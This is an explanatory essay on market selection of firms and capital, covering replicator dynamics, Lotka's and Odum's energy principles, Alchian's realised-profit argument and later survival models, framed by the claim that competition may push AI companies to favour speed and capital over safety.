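# Market selection of firms and capital: durability, speed and scale, and the case of AI companies

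## What it means to say that markets select firms

Market selection is the process by which some firms gain market share or capital while others shrink or close, depending on their results. Economists have long compared it to natural selection. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm's survival depends on the profits it actually makes, regardless of the reasoning behind them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces how other economists used similar arguments to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. The comparison is now also used to warn that competition among companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) may reward whichever secures money and electricity and grows fastest, whether or not its products are good or safe.

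To say that a market selects for a trait is to say that firms with the trait do better than firms without it, and so come to make up more of the industry. A trait can be anything about a firm that lasts long enough to matter, such as how much it borrows or how long it tests a product before release. Doing better means only growing faster than competitors or being more likely to survive. The technical term for this is fitness, and it does not imply merit. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) remark in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* that selection would still occur if a dictator shut down the most efficient firms.

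### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual conditions for selection come from *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the evolutionary biologist Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in whatever affects survival and reproduction (heredity). And the variants must survive or reproduce at different rates (differential propagation).

Lewontin stressed how little this assumes. It doesn't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the population, even though it takes nothing from the other. Similarly, selection can be strong in a booming industry where every company is growing and hiring and none goes bankrupt.

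Firms clearly vary, but it is less obvious how they inherit traits, since most firms have no offspring. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) argues that habits, customs, rules and routines play the role in social life that genes play in biology. The general term is retention, which covers anything that carries a firm's traits forward in time, such as staff training their successors, a rival imitating the firm, or a buyer taking over the business and keeping its methods. Aldrich and colleagues hold that the same general principles apply to firms and organisms, just as the laws of motion apply to both planets and billiard balls, so they deny that they are drawing an analogy. That seems right, but most of the explanation still depends on details such as how faithfully firms copy a routine and how long they keep it.

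The trait also has to remain stable while selection acts on it, a requirement Hodgson and Knudsen set. If a company tests its products thoroughly one year, barely tests them the next, and goes bankrupt in the third, we can learn little from its bankruptcy about which habit the market selected against.

Biologists use the word "sorting" when some animals survive and others do not. To call it selection, one also has to identify what made the difference. A wolverine or an avalanche may kill some of a herd of reindeer, and the survivors might be faster on average in either case, but speed regularly affects which animals survive only when a wolverine is hunting them.

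An experiment can use a control to separate the effects of selection from other causes of change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of twenty AI agents that answer arithmetic problems for payment. The agents differ only in their written instructions. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. A new agent then replaces it, with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. The control has no money. Two randomly chosen agents drop out each round, and their replacements get altered copies of the instructions of randomly chosen parents. Profit doesn't affect which instructions are passed on, so any steady drift in the control must come from the copying itself. Nobody can run this control on a real industry, so evidence from company records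 is more open to dispute.

A population may not change even when all three conditions hold. In an example from Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, taller individuals have slightly more offspring than shorter ones, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, and the two effects cancel. The same could happen among firms if careful companies won more customers but became less careful as they grew. Economists who study productivity face the same problem, and they split productivity growth into a within effect, from firms improving themselves, and a between effect, from market share moving to better firms. Only the between effect reflects selection, and even that is an indirect and imprecise measure of it, according to *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015).

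### Four processes under one name

People who say that markets select firms may mean any of four things. One is closure. As Blume and Easley describe, a firm can fail because a run of losses uses up its retained earnings or because investors refuse it more money. Closure only removes firms, so the process can continue only if new ones enter. Otherwise each round would leave less variety, until one firm or none remained.

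Market share can move without any closures, as customers shift their spending from one firm to another. New capital can move independently of both, because lenders and investors act on what they expect. A firm with few customers and no profit may therefore still receive a large part of the money going into its industry. Practices spread when other firms copy what a successful firm does. Hodgson and Knudsen also count as copying a headquarters that opens one branch after another to the same template. Because copies are never exact, copying introduces new variation and can continue indefinitely, whereas selection by closure alone would eventually stop.

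These processes can affect the same firm differently. A firm may lose customers while investors pour money into it, or go bankrupt after all its rivals have copied its best idea. Models often combine the processes anyway. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives a single equation for the shares of two trading behaviours, and attributes the growth of the better performer to "imitation and capital flows". The simulated market of arithmetic agents combines closure with copying. Combining them is harmless in a model, where either process raises the share of the successful behaviour. It is more of a problem when interpreting evidence, because a count of bankruptcies does not show how much firms copy one another, and a large investment does not show that customers have moved.

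### The replicator equation

For changes of share there is a standard piece of arithmetic, the replicator equation. It is the rule that a firm's share rises in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average:

new share = old share × own growth factor ÷ average growth factor

or, in symbols, *s*′ = *s* × *w* / *w̄*. Here *s* is the firm's share now and *s*′ its share one period later. The growth factor *w* is 1.10 for a firm that grows by 10%. The average, *w̄*, weights each firm's growth factor by its share.

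If two firms each hold half of a market, and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 5%, the average growth factor is 1.075. After a year the faster firm holds 0.5 × 1.10 ÷ 1.075, or about 51.2%. The ratio of its share to the slower firm's rises by 4.8% every year (1.10 ÷ 1.05), so after 20 years it holds about 72%. If the firms again start from equal shares, but one triples each year while the other doubles, the faster firm holds 60% after one year and about 84% after four. The faster firm would take about 47 years to reach 90% in the first case and between five and six years in the second.

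After four years, the slower firm in the second pair is sixteen times its original size. A firm can therefore fall behind its rival while growing very fast, and its managers might not see this as failure.

*Levels of structural change* (2020), an analysis of China's economic development, defines a firm's fitness as the growth in share it actually achieves. This makes the equation true by definition, and it guarantees that the shares always add up to 100%. The equation becomes a claim about the world only when fitness is replaced by some other measurable trait. Dosi and colleagues write a version in which a firm's share grows or shrinks according to how far its productivity is above or below the industry average. That could be false, since productive firms might fail to grow. One could test borrowing or care over safety in the same way.

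The worked examples also depend on several assumptions. In the biological version, *Evolution and Natural Selection* assumes exact copying and no arrivals from outside. The version for firms must also assume that no firms merge and that growth rates stay constant throughout the calculation. Twenty years is a long time for one firm to keep the same growth advantage over another, and four years may be too when growth factors are as large as two and three.

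### Durability, speed and scale

Fitness can mean growth or survival, and a firm can have one without the other. This report therefore distinguishes three traits. Durability is a high chance of still operating after many years, including bad ones. Speed is fast growth or frequent product releases over a short period. Scale is size in output, capital or computing power, together with the advantages that come from size.

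A firm can be durable, fast-growing or large without being all three. A family hotel with twelve rooms might last two centuries. A start-up might triple its sales on borrowed money but have to close if it misses one payment. A huge manufacturer in a dying trade has scale for now, but little else. These traits can support each other, since fast growth is one way to become large and a large firm may have the reserves to survive a recession. They can also conflict, because a firm that borrows to grow must repay the debt even in a bad year.

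Suppose the tripling firm from the example above has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, and the doubling firm has no such risk. After four years the tripling firm is still ahead on average, at about 33 times its starting size against 16, but the chance that it still exists is only 41%. Which firm is fitter depends on whether fitness means average growth or the chance of survival. Biologists have the same difficulty. One common definition of fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring, so an organism with an even chance of having none or ten has a fitness of five. *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that this expected number sometimes predicts evolutionary change badly.

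Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether merely lasting counts as success in evolution. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, discusses the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard's example of the quaking aspen, a tree that can send up new trunks from its roots instead of producing separate trees. Such groves can survive for thousands of years, and the largest probably covers more than 100 acres. In the terms used for firms, it has durability and scale but no offspring. Papale objects that a population whose members only persist will most likely die out before it can build up useful new traits. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, are more willing to call survival alone a form of natural selection, because individuals with traits that help them last become a growing share of the survivors. Godfrey-Smith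 had been more skeptical, calling selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Papale's objection probably carries less weight for firms, because they can change their methods during their lifetimes and new firms replace those that exit.

### The claim about AI companies

The warning about AI companies combines several of these ideas, and it is easier to examine as five steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

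1. **AI companies need large amounts of money and electricity.** The relevant evidence is what they spend, how much power they use, and whether a shortage of either has held any of them back. A large electricity bill would not be enough. If every serious competitor can pay it, it does not decide between them.

2. **Capital goes where investors expect repayment.** What matters on this view is repayable profit: earnings that arrive soon enough and reliably enough to repay lenders and investors on their terms. One would look at the terms of loans and share sales, and at whether companies with poorer prospects paid more for their money or went without.

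3. **Faster growers attract more capital.** Growth and funding cause each other, so a correlation between them settles little. The order of events matters, as do comparisons between companies that resemble each other in most respects except how fast they were growing.

4. **Buyers do not pay the full value of safety.** Some of the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people who neither bought nor sold it, which economists call an externality. Testing this step means finding out what customers will give up, in price or performance, for a safer product, and comparing that with the harm it prevents. The second quantity is much the harder to estimate.

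5. **So careful companies lose ground.** Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, assert roughly this when they write that firms with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing to their competitors. The evidence would have to include a measure of care that predates the outcome, and then a record of market share, funding and closures. It would also have to show that care itself costs speed or money.

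If safety is expensive and customers will not pay for it, careful companies could lose market share even with ample capital for everyone. Competition for money and electricity could also make them lose share, possibly sooner, because investors can cut off a company's funds before its customers have made up their minds. Safety methods could still spread through the industry if rivals copied them from a careful company before it shrank.

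## 1922 to 1957: energy and profit proposed as what selection rewards

The replicator equation does not explain why one competitor grows faster than another. In 1922 the American mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka proposed that, among living things, the reason is the capture of energy. Alchian proposed profit as the reason for firms in 1950. The claim that markets favour companies with the most electricity and the most money conflates these two answers. Separating them is useful because a firm has to pay for its electricity, while a plant gets sunlight for free.

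### Lotka's principle

Lotka, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, started from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things struggle above all over available energy, meaning energy in a form that can do work. Sciubba (2011) points out in *What did Lotka really say?* that Lotka meant available energy, not energy in general. Fish, for example, cannot live on the heat in the sea, even though there is an enormous amount of it.

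A species can get more energy in two ways. It can take energy that its competitors would otherwise have used, as a tree does when it grows above its neighbours and shades them. Or it can tap energy that nothing was using, as a plant does when it colonises bare rock. Selection favours a species that does either, but only the second increases the total flow of energy through living things. Lotka concluded that selection raises this total flow as long as unused energy and matter remain. He wrote that the flow tends towards a maximum "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is ...".

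The flow of energy can rise even if the amount of living matter stays the same. Lotka calculated that American farms produced about 137 trillion kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year instead of once, the same land could feed twice as many people, although the average crop standing in the fields would be no bigger. Similarly, a shop can double its sales without holding more stock if it sells through that stock twice as often.

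Lotka added that evolution might not move in the direction selection favoured, because selection can only increase types that already exist. He admitted that biologists knew little about what produced new types, but thought it probable that, with so many possible, some that captured more energy would turn up sooner or later. The same limitation applies to firms. A cheaper way of making steel may be possible, but competition cannot favour it until some firm tries it.

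In an addendum, Lotka considered an opposing view from a recent book by James Johnstone, who argued that life slows the dissipation of energy because selection weeds out wasteful activity. Lotka doubted this, because the first animals in a world of plants must have sped dissipation up, but he thought the two views could be reconciled. When the supply of energy is fixed, he argued, the advantage goes to the organism that makes the most economical use of what it captures. When the supply can expand, economy still helps but eventually isn't enough, because the competing species will be equally economical and the one better at tapping new sources will win.

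He also conceded that he had not established what "compatible with the constraints" meant, which seems to me the main weakness of the principle. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But physics implies only that every organism needs available energy, not that an organism which harvests more will leave more descendants. A bird that feeds for longer takes in more energy, but it may also be more likely to meet a hawk. One can count the hawk as a constraint, but the principle predicts less with each constraint added this way.

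### Speed against efficiency

In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton described a trade-off that Lotka had not. Odum had wondered why photosynthesis is so inefficient, and their paper, *Time's Speed Regulator*, suggested that more efficient processes run more slowly. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, retell the paper's main example, a pulley with a basket at each end of the rope. Rocks in one basket go down and pull up coal in the other. If the coal is much lighter than the rocks, it rises quickly, but each trip delivers very little. If it weighs almost as much as the rocks, each trip delivers a lot, but the coal rises very slowly. The pulley lifts the most coal per hour with a load in between.

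To find out where, assume that the speed is proportional to the driving force minus the load. Call the driving force *F* (the weight of the rocks) and the load *L* (the weight of the coal), with *k* a constant:

speed = *k* × (*F* − *L*)

useful power = load × speed = *k* × *L* × (*F* − *L*)

Useful power is zero when there is no load, and also when the load equals the force, because then nothing moves. Between these points the curve is symmetrical, so it peaks halfway, at *L* = *F*/2. The falling rocks supply power equal to *F* × speed, so the efficiency is *L*/*F*, or 50% at the peak. The other half of the energy becomes heat.

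Under the same formula, useful power falls as the load moves away from the peak in either direction. A machine loaded to 90% of the driving force is 90% efficient but yields only 36% of the maximum useful power. A machine loaded to 10% yields the same useful power but consumes nine times as much energy.

Odum and Pinkerton proposed that natural systems tend to settle at the efficiency that gives maximum power, an idea Odum later named the maximum power principle. They also wrote that this efficiency "may never exceed 50 per cent" of the ideal (quoted in Schymanski and Westhoff, 2020, *A blueprint for thermodynamically consistent box models*).

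That limit depends on the assumption about speed, which is reasonable when drag holds the baskets back. Hall and McWhirter describe the pulley as having negligible friction, but without friction the baskets accelerate all the way and the answer changes. The acceleration is proportional to (*F* − *L*)/(*F* + *L*), because the net pull has to move both weights. For a trip of fixed height starting from rest, average speed goes up with the square root of the acceleration. Writing *x* for *L*/*F*, the average useful power is therefore proportional to

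*x* × √((1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*))

This peaks where *x*² + *x* = 1, at an efficiency of about 62%. *02 OamLab V1.10* (Boyle, 2017) reports the same figure from a computer simulation in which chains of pulley machines compete for a scarce resource, reproduce by splitting, and mutate.

Curzon and Ahlborn's *Efficiency of a Carnot engine at maximum power output* (1975) gives another answer, for a heat engine whose power depends on how fast heat can flow in and out of it. The engine's efficiency at maximum power is 1 − √(*T*₂/*T*₁), where *T*₁ is the absolute temperature of the heat source and *T*₂ that of the surroundings. With a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the efficiency is 29%, which is 59% of the ideal efficiency of 50%. In this model, efficiency at maximum power is always more than half the ideal, whereas Odum and Pinkerton had said it could never be.

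So the 50% figure does not hold in general. The trade-off is more robust, because in all three cases almost nothing happens at the most efficient setting.

There is little evidence for the further claim that selection pushes living things towards maximum power. Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, looked through 520 papers that cite Lotka or Odum and Pinkerton. They found no widely accepted derivation of the principle and few studies that had tested it in ecosystems. Hall, who has worked on the idea for decades, acknowledges that Odum never really tested it and sometimes called a direct test extremely difficult or impossible.

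Hall and two colleagues later measured photosynthesis and respiration at different heights in the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. They had predicted that net photosynthesis, their measure of useful power, would be highest partway up the mountain, and it was. But this could happen without any selection for power. Respiration falls with height because the air is cooler, and gross photosynthesis falls because there is more cloud, so the difference between them may well peak in the middle. A better test would be whether more powerful organisms displace less powerful ones. Hall and McWhirter also cite the growth in machines' power, from a man pushing a lever at about 0.05 horsepower to a 1970 nuclear power plant at about 1.5 million. That growth fits the principle, but it would also fit if people had just wanted more goods and found cheaper fuel.

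### When energy has a price

Odum applied the principle to human societies. He believed that a society that chose to use fossil fuels sparingly would be overtaken by societies that used more, at least while fuel was abundant. In the 1960s he thought the United States should keep competing to use fossil fuels, although his graduate students wanted less industry and less pollution. Near the end of his life he expected fuel to become scarce, and he argued that selection would begin to favour more efficient societies.

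Firms are harder to fit into this picture than societies because they buy their energy. Salamon, Hoffmann and colleagues (2001), in *What Conditions Make Minimum Entropy Production Equivalent to Maximum Power Production?*, treat an engine as a business that buys fuel and sells power. The most profitable way to run it lies somewhere between maximum power and minimum waste, depending on the prices of fuel and power. They also note that a firm can usually save unburned fuel for later. A green plant can't save the sunlight it misses.

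One can see how much prices matter by adding them to the first pulley. Suppose its owner buys input energy at price *c* per unit and sells useful energy at price *p*. Profit is then

*p* × useful power − *c* × input power

and it is greatest when the efficiency equals ½ × (1 + *c*/*p*). If the input is free, the best efficiency is 50%, as Odum and Pinkerton found. If a unit of input costs half as much as a unit of output sells for, the best efficiency is 75%. An owner who still ran the machine at maximum power would earn nothing, because each unit sold would use up two units of input, and those would cost as much as the sale brought in. A rival who ran an identical machine more slowly would make money. If profits decide who survives, the firm with the most power is the one that closes.

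For firms, then, energy capture is not a good general measure of fitness. An aluminium smelter uses far more electricity than a law firm but is not more likely to survive because of it. Between two smelters with equal output, the one that uses less electricity has the advantage. Energy capture matters more directly when a firm can't buy more energy at any reasonable price, as might happen to an AI company waiting years for a grid connection. Even then, the company needs customers who will pay for what it does with the electricity.

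The biologist Leigh Van Valen's version is closer to business. In *Energy and Evolution*, he proposed that selection maximises only the energy an organism uses for growth and reproduction, not the energy it spends on staying alive. The energy for growth and reproduction resembles the income a firm has left for expansion after paying its costs.

Lotka's contrast between scarcity and abundance probably also applies to firms, with money in place of energy. When investors supply capital cheaply and many potential customers have no supplier yet, a firm may gain more by expanding than by cutting costs. When capital is expensive and rivals already serve every customer, cutting costs should matter more. These are reasonable guesses by analogy, and Lotka's argument doesn't establish them.

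### Alchian on realised profit

Alchian reached his theory through a dispute among economists in the 1940s about how managers think. Richard Lester argued that businesspeople do not weigh the cost of one more unit of output or labour against the income it brings, and Fritz Machlup argued that they do. Alchian considered both positions irrelevant. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) also traces the theory to his work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force. Working on military planning there convinced him that uncertainty was a basic obstacle to the standard theory of the firm.

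*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins by arguing that "maximise profit" is not usable advice when the future is uncertain. Each course of action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One course may have a higher average result but also a larger risk of heavy loss. A manager can prefer one range to another, but neither is the maximum. Managers can tell which choice would have earned most only after the event, which is too late to guide their decision.

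Firms still survive or fail by the profit they actually make. That profit has to be positive but need not be the largest possible, so a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, where the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. A market can therefore reward a method that is far from the best possible, as long as no competitor has a better one.

He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" people instead of careful ones who gather facts. But the kind of firm that earns the highest profits may not be the kind most likely to survive. Suppose that a hundred careful firms each earn 5% a year, while a hundred bold firms each have an even chance every year of gaining or losing 30%. After one year, the fifty or so most profitable firms are all bold, although the bold firms have earned nothing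 on average. After five years, about three bold firms will have gained every year and grown to 3.7 times their original size, while the careful firms have grown by only 28%. If a single loss puts a firm out of business, those three are the only bold firms left, compared with all hundred careful ones.

Uncertainty therefore puts many lucky gamblers at the top, but it doesn't make gambling a good way to survive. Alchian's remark is more convincing where nobody can tell in advance which course is safe, so being careful offers no protection.

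Alchian shows how much can happen without foresight by imagining thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so the travellers on the other roads soon run out of fuel. Those still moving were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the stations then move to another road, the traffic moves there too without any traveller changing course, because some who had been stranded can drive again and the previously successful ones stop.

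Alchian says that the environment has "adopted" these travellers, not that they have adapted to it. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict where the travellers will be without knowing what they think. The prediction requires only that their routes vary enough for somebody to be on a road with petrol.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the industry's average shifts towards capital. A survey would miss this shift because every manager would report no change. In the terms used for productivity, the whole shift is a between effect.

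Alchian first assumes that firms act at random, which he does not believe of real firms, to show what the market could do alone. He then adds two kinds of deliberate behaviour. The first is imitation. Managers who can't work out the best action copy what successful firms appear to have in common, which is how Alchian explains customary mark-ups and standard accounting ratios. The copies are imperfect, so a firm may do something new by accident, prosper partly because of it, and then be copied itself. He concludes that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

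The second is trial and error, and he doubts that it would lead firms to the best position. He compares a firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always moving upwards it can reach the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to climb down. If conditions are also changing, the firm can't learn much by comparing today's result with last year's. A failed trial may also put it out of business.

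How common a practice becomes therefore depends on both the probability that some firm tries it and the probability that a firm which tries it survives. A very profitable practice can still be rare if few firms try it. Lotka had drawn almost the same distinction between what produces new types and what selects among them.

### Borel's coin game

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that chance alone could explain a firm's long survival, which people often take as a sign that it is well run. In the example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once per second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs.

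The chance that a pair has not returned to equality after 2*n* tosses is about 1/√(π*n*). A pair makes 28,800 tosses a day, or about 105 million in ten years of daily play, so *n* is about 52.6 million and the chance is roughly 1 in 12,850. Of a million pairs, about 78 would not have returned to equality after ten years, and about eight after a thousand years. Alchian's numbers are a little higher, but he may have been counting players instead of pairs.

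| Time played | Pairs left out of a million | Chance that a remaining pair finishes within the next year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 4,700 | 95% |
| 1 year | 246 | 29% |
| 10 years | 78 | 5% |
| 100 years | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 8 | 0.05% |

The last column shows that the longer a pair has been playing, the less likely it is to finish soon, even though the coins are always fair. Alchian does not mention this. It happens because pairs that last have usually built up a big lead. After ten years, the leader in a surviving pair is ahead by about 12,850 tosses on average, and it takes a long time to lose that many. Cash reserves can do the same for firms. So if old firms close less often than young ones, they may be better managed, or they may have been lucky early and still have the money. In either case their reserves make them durable from now on, but we can't infer that they have a method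 worth copying.

No player in the game has a trait that affects the result, so it is an example of sorting without selection, in the biologists' sense of those words. Alchian used it to argue that nobody can tell whether old firms owe their age to luck without knowing how many firms started, how much each one staked and how often. With that information, one could calculate how many would survive by chance and compare this with the actual number. Alchian did not claim that luck explained the old firms, and even suggested that the real economy might have too few long-lived firms for a theory of pure luck.

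### Do the survivors maximise profit?

Other economists soon drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea. Stephen Enke, who had urged his colleague Alchian to write up the argument, wrote in 1951 that under active competition only firms that had "almost or completely" found their best position, whether by luck or skill, would survive in the long run. Economists could therefore predict an industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximise profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that, given natural selection, one could accept the hypothesis of profit maximisation largely because "it summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival" (both quoted in Luo 2009, *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*).

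To see what they added to Alchian, suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for 80, 90 and 100 cents, and the price is 110 cents. All three make a profit, so on Alchian's account all three survive. Now a fourth bakery opens with a cost of 70 cents. It expands until the price falls to 75 cents, and the other three close unless they can match that price. If this keeps happening, a firm eventually needs the lowest possible cost to survive, not just a lower cost than its current rivals.

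For this to work, some bakery has to discover the 70-cent method and be able to grow. Conditions also have to stay the same long enough that the 70-cent method is still the best one when the others close. And the three older bakeries must not have another source of money. Friedman recognised this last condition when he wrote that a business which failed to act like a maximiser could continue only with resources from outside. Outside funding is a large exception in any industry where investors cover years of losses.

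Enke limited his claim to active competition and the long run, which makes it plausible. Alchian was more cautious, warning that economists might be assuming too much if they expected firms to converge on the action that perfect foresight would have chosen, because only actions that somebody has tried can succeed. Later mathematical models gave conflicting answers, and in Luo's model the strong conclusion holds only as firms become tiny relative to the market, entry costs become very small and enough time passes.

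I find Alchian's weaker claim more persuasive for most real industries, but it gives less support to the view that markets find the best methods. If survivors are only better than their actual rivals, a widespread practice has been shown to be little more than good enough under past conditions.

### Penrose and Koopmans

The economist Edith Penrose objected to the whole approach in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). She argued that animals mostly have to take their surroundings as they find them, but people who run firms have purposes and may try to change their surroundings to suit the firm, as well as adapting the firm to its surroundings. She also argued that the theory depends on human motives, even though it was supposed to work without them. Competition among firms arises because people start businesses in the hope of profit, not because, like animals, they produce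 more offspring than can survive.

She also had political reasons. According to Levallois, in *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "a Bad Thing"?* (2011), she suspected that such analogies had a conservative bias, like social Darwinism, which had used natural selection to defend existing inequalities. The suspicion has some basis, since it is easy to slide from "this firm survived" to "this firm deserved to survive". But it doesn't fit Alchian's paper well, because his travellers from Chicago do nothing to deserve their success, and he uses the coin game to warn against admiring survivors.

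Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory stood independently of the biological analogy. He had added the analogy only because readers of an earlier draft without it thought it would help. Levallois suggests that this reply may have been an easy way to avoid the criticism, but also argues that the theory's logic was statistical and owed more to physics than to biology. If so, the theory does not require firms to have genes.

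The reply does not deal with Penrose's point about surroundings. In the Chicago example, nothing the travellers do changes where the petrol stations are. But a rich enough traveller could pay for a station on her own road, or persuade the government to close the others. Some travellers would still run out of fuel, so there would still be selection, but an economist could no longer predict the winners from the position of the petrol alone, because that position would depend partly on who was already winning. The problem is more serious the larger a firm is compared with its market, since a company that employs half the town may be able to change the local rents and laws that a corner shop has to accept.

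Tjalling Koopmans, in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), made a different objection to Friedman's use of the argument. If economists believe in profit maximisation because selection removes the firms that fail to maximise, he wrote, they should make selection the starting assumption and work out what follows. Profit maximisation would then hold in some circumstances but not others. Koopmans expected it to show most clearly in industries that are easy to enter and where the struggle to survive is hardest. Economists would also have to explain why only some industries are like that. Neither Alchian nor Friedman had supplied a mathematical model that could answer such questions, and economists began to build them in the 1960s.

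## 1964 to 2017: mathematical models of which firms and investors survive

In 1964 and 1971, and again in a 1982 book with Richard Nelson, the American economist Sidney Winter built models of the kind Koopmans had asked for. In these models a firm pays for its growth out of past profits, so a firm that earns 12% on its capital and reinvests all the profit grows by 12%. A firm's return on capital can therefore serve as its fitness in the replicator equation. As Blume and Easley point out, Nelson and Winter also assumed that prices stay fixed and that every firm can use the same technology. Under these assumptions, one way of running a firm is the most profitable whatever other firms do. Firms that follow it grow fastest and eventually hold nearly all the capital, so the industry behaves as if every firm maximised profit.

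So Friedman's conclusion follows from a set of precise but strong assumptions. Nelson and Winter noted that the most profitable rule under some market conditions may not be so under others, but they did not work out what happens when the growth of the winning firms changes those conditions. The model also leaves out bad luck, which can close a well-run firm.

### Firms that pay out too much

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added random earnings. Their firm holds a reserve of cash, earns amounts that vary randomly around an average, and closes the first time the reserve reaches zero. The owners decide how much to take out and when. Maximising profit means choosing the payments to the owners with the highest expected value today, where a later payment counts for less than an earlier one. Dutta and Radner did not define profit as earnings,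 because a firm that maximised earnings would never pay its owners anything.

Under the best policy, the owners take nothing while the reserve is below a threshold and immediately take any excess above it. Another dollar in reserve makes closure less likely, but this protection is worth less the larger the reserve already is. At the threshold it is worth exactly a dollar, and above the threshold it is worth less, so the owners would rather take the excess.

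The reserve of a profit-maximising firm therefore never grows beyond a fixed size. Each time the reserve reaches that size, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it up before it recovers. Even if this chance is small, the firm faces it repeatedly and so is certain to fail eventually. Dutta and Radner also proved that the average time to failure is finite.

That time depends heavily on how impatient the owners are. Take a firm that earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Solving the model for three interest rates gives:

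| Interest rate | Largest reserve kept | Average life from that reserve |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | $84 million | 121 years |
| 10% | $57 million | 28 years |
| 20% | $36 million | 6.5 years |

The firm is certain to fail eventually, but at a discount rate of 5% it lasts 121 years on average, long enough to satisfy most owners. At 20%, the same business, with the same customers and costs, lasts less than seven years on average. Its owners value early payments so highly that a short life suits them, so the early failure does not mean they made a mistake.

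Other policies give a firm some chance of lasting forever. If it pays a steady dividend *d* that is smaller than its average earnings *m*, that chance is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *d*)*y*/*v*)

where *y* is the starting reserve and *v* the variance of a year's earnings. If the firm in the example starts with $84 million and pays $5 million a year, it has an 88% chance of never failing. If it pays $8 million, the chance is 57%, and if it pays $10 million or more, it is zero. The reserve of a firm that survives keeps growing, so each further year is safer than the last.

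Investors might refuse to fund such a firm. At 5% interest, a claim on the steady $5 million is worth about $94 million, while one on the profit-maximising firm with the same reserve is worth $200 million. Dutta and Radner reply that the best projects are scarce. An entrepreneur with an unusually good project only has to offer investors the going return, and can keep the rest of the gain in the firm as a reserve. The argument fails if anybody can copy the best project instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only firms that maximised profit, but it holds if copying takes even a short time.

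The conclusion holds even if new firms keep entering. Suppose ten profit-maximising firms with an average life of 28 years start up every year, along with one firm that happens to last forever. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 280, while the number of permanent firms grows by one a year. After about 280 years the permanent firms outnumber the profit-maximisers, whose share keeps falling towards zero.

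These time spans are the main reason not to read too much into the result. Dutta and Radner also mention ways real firms might escape it. Investors may rescue a firm that runs out of cash, although they would probably stop if each rescue cost more than the last. A buyer may take over a firm that has built up cash and pay the reserve out, which would remove some of the survivors. But takeovers are expensive, so the threat of one would probably limit reserves without eliminating them. The result is most relevant where earnings vary a lot and owners want their money back quickly, and so see the reserve that makes a firm durable as idle money.

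### When growth changes prices

Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) left luck out and let prices change. In its main model, each firm has one owner, who knows future prices but can't borrow, lend or invest in anyone else's firm. The firm buys inputs with the money it has kept and sells the output one period later.

Part of Friedman's argument holds. If two firms have equally patient owners and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other's share of capital shrinks to nothing. A more patient owner can make up for running a firm badly by spending less and reinvesting more. But even when every firm does the best it can with its own technology, the industry may not end up with the best technologies.

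In one example, four firms turn the same input into two goods, *x* and *y*:

| Firm | Units of *x* from one unit of input | Units of *y* from one unit of input |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

C and D are wasteful. If 90% of C's input went to A and the rest to B, they would produce 0.905 of *x* and 0.19 of *y*, more of both than C produces. Splitting D's input 30% to A and 70% to B would likewise produce more of both than D does. An efficient economy would therefore use only A and B.

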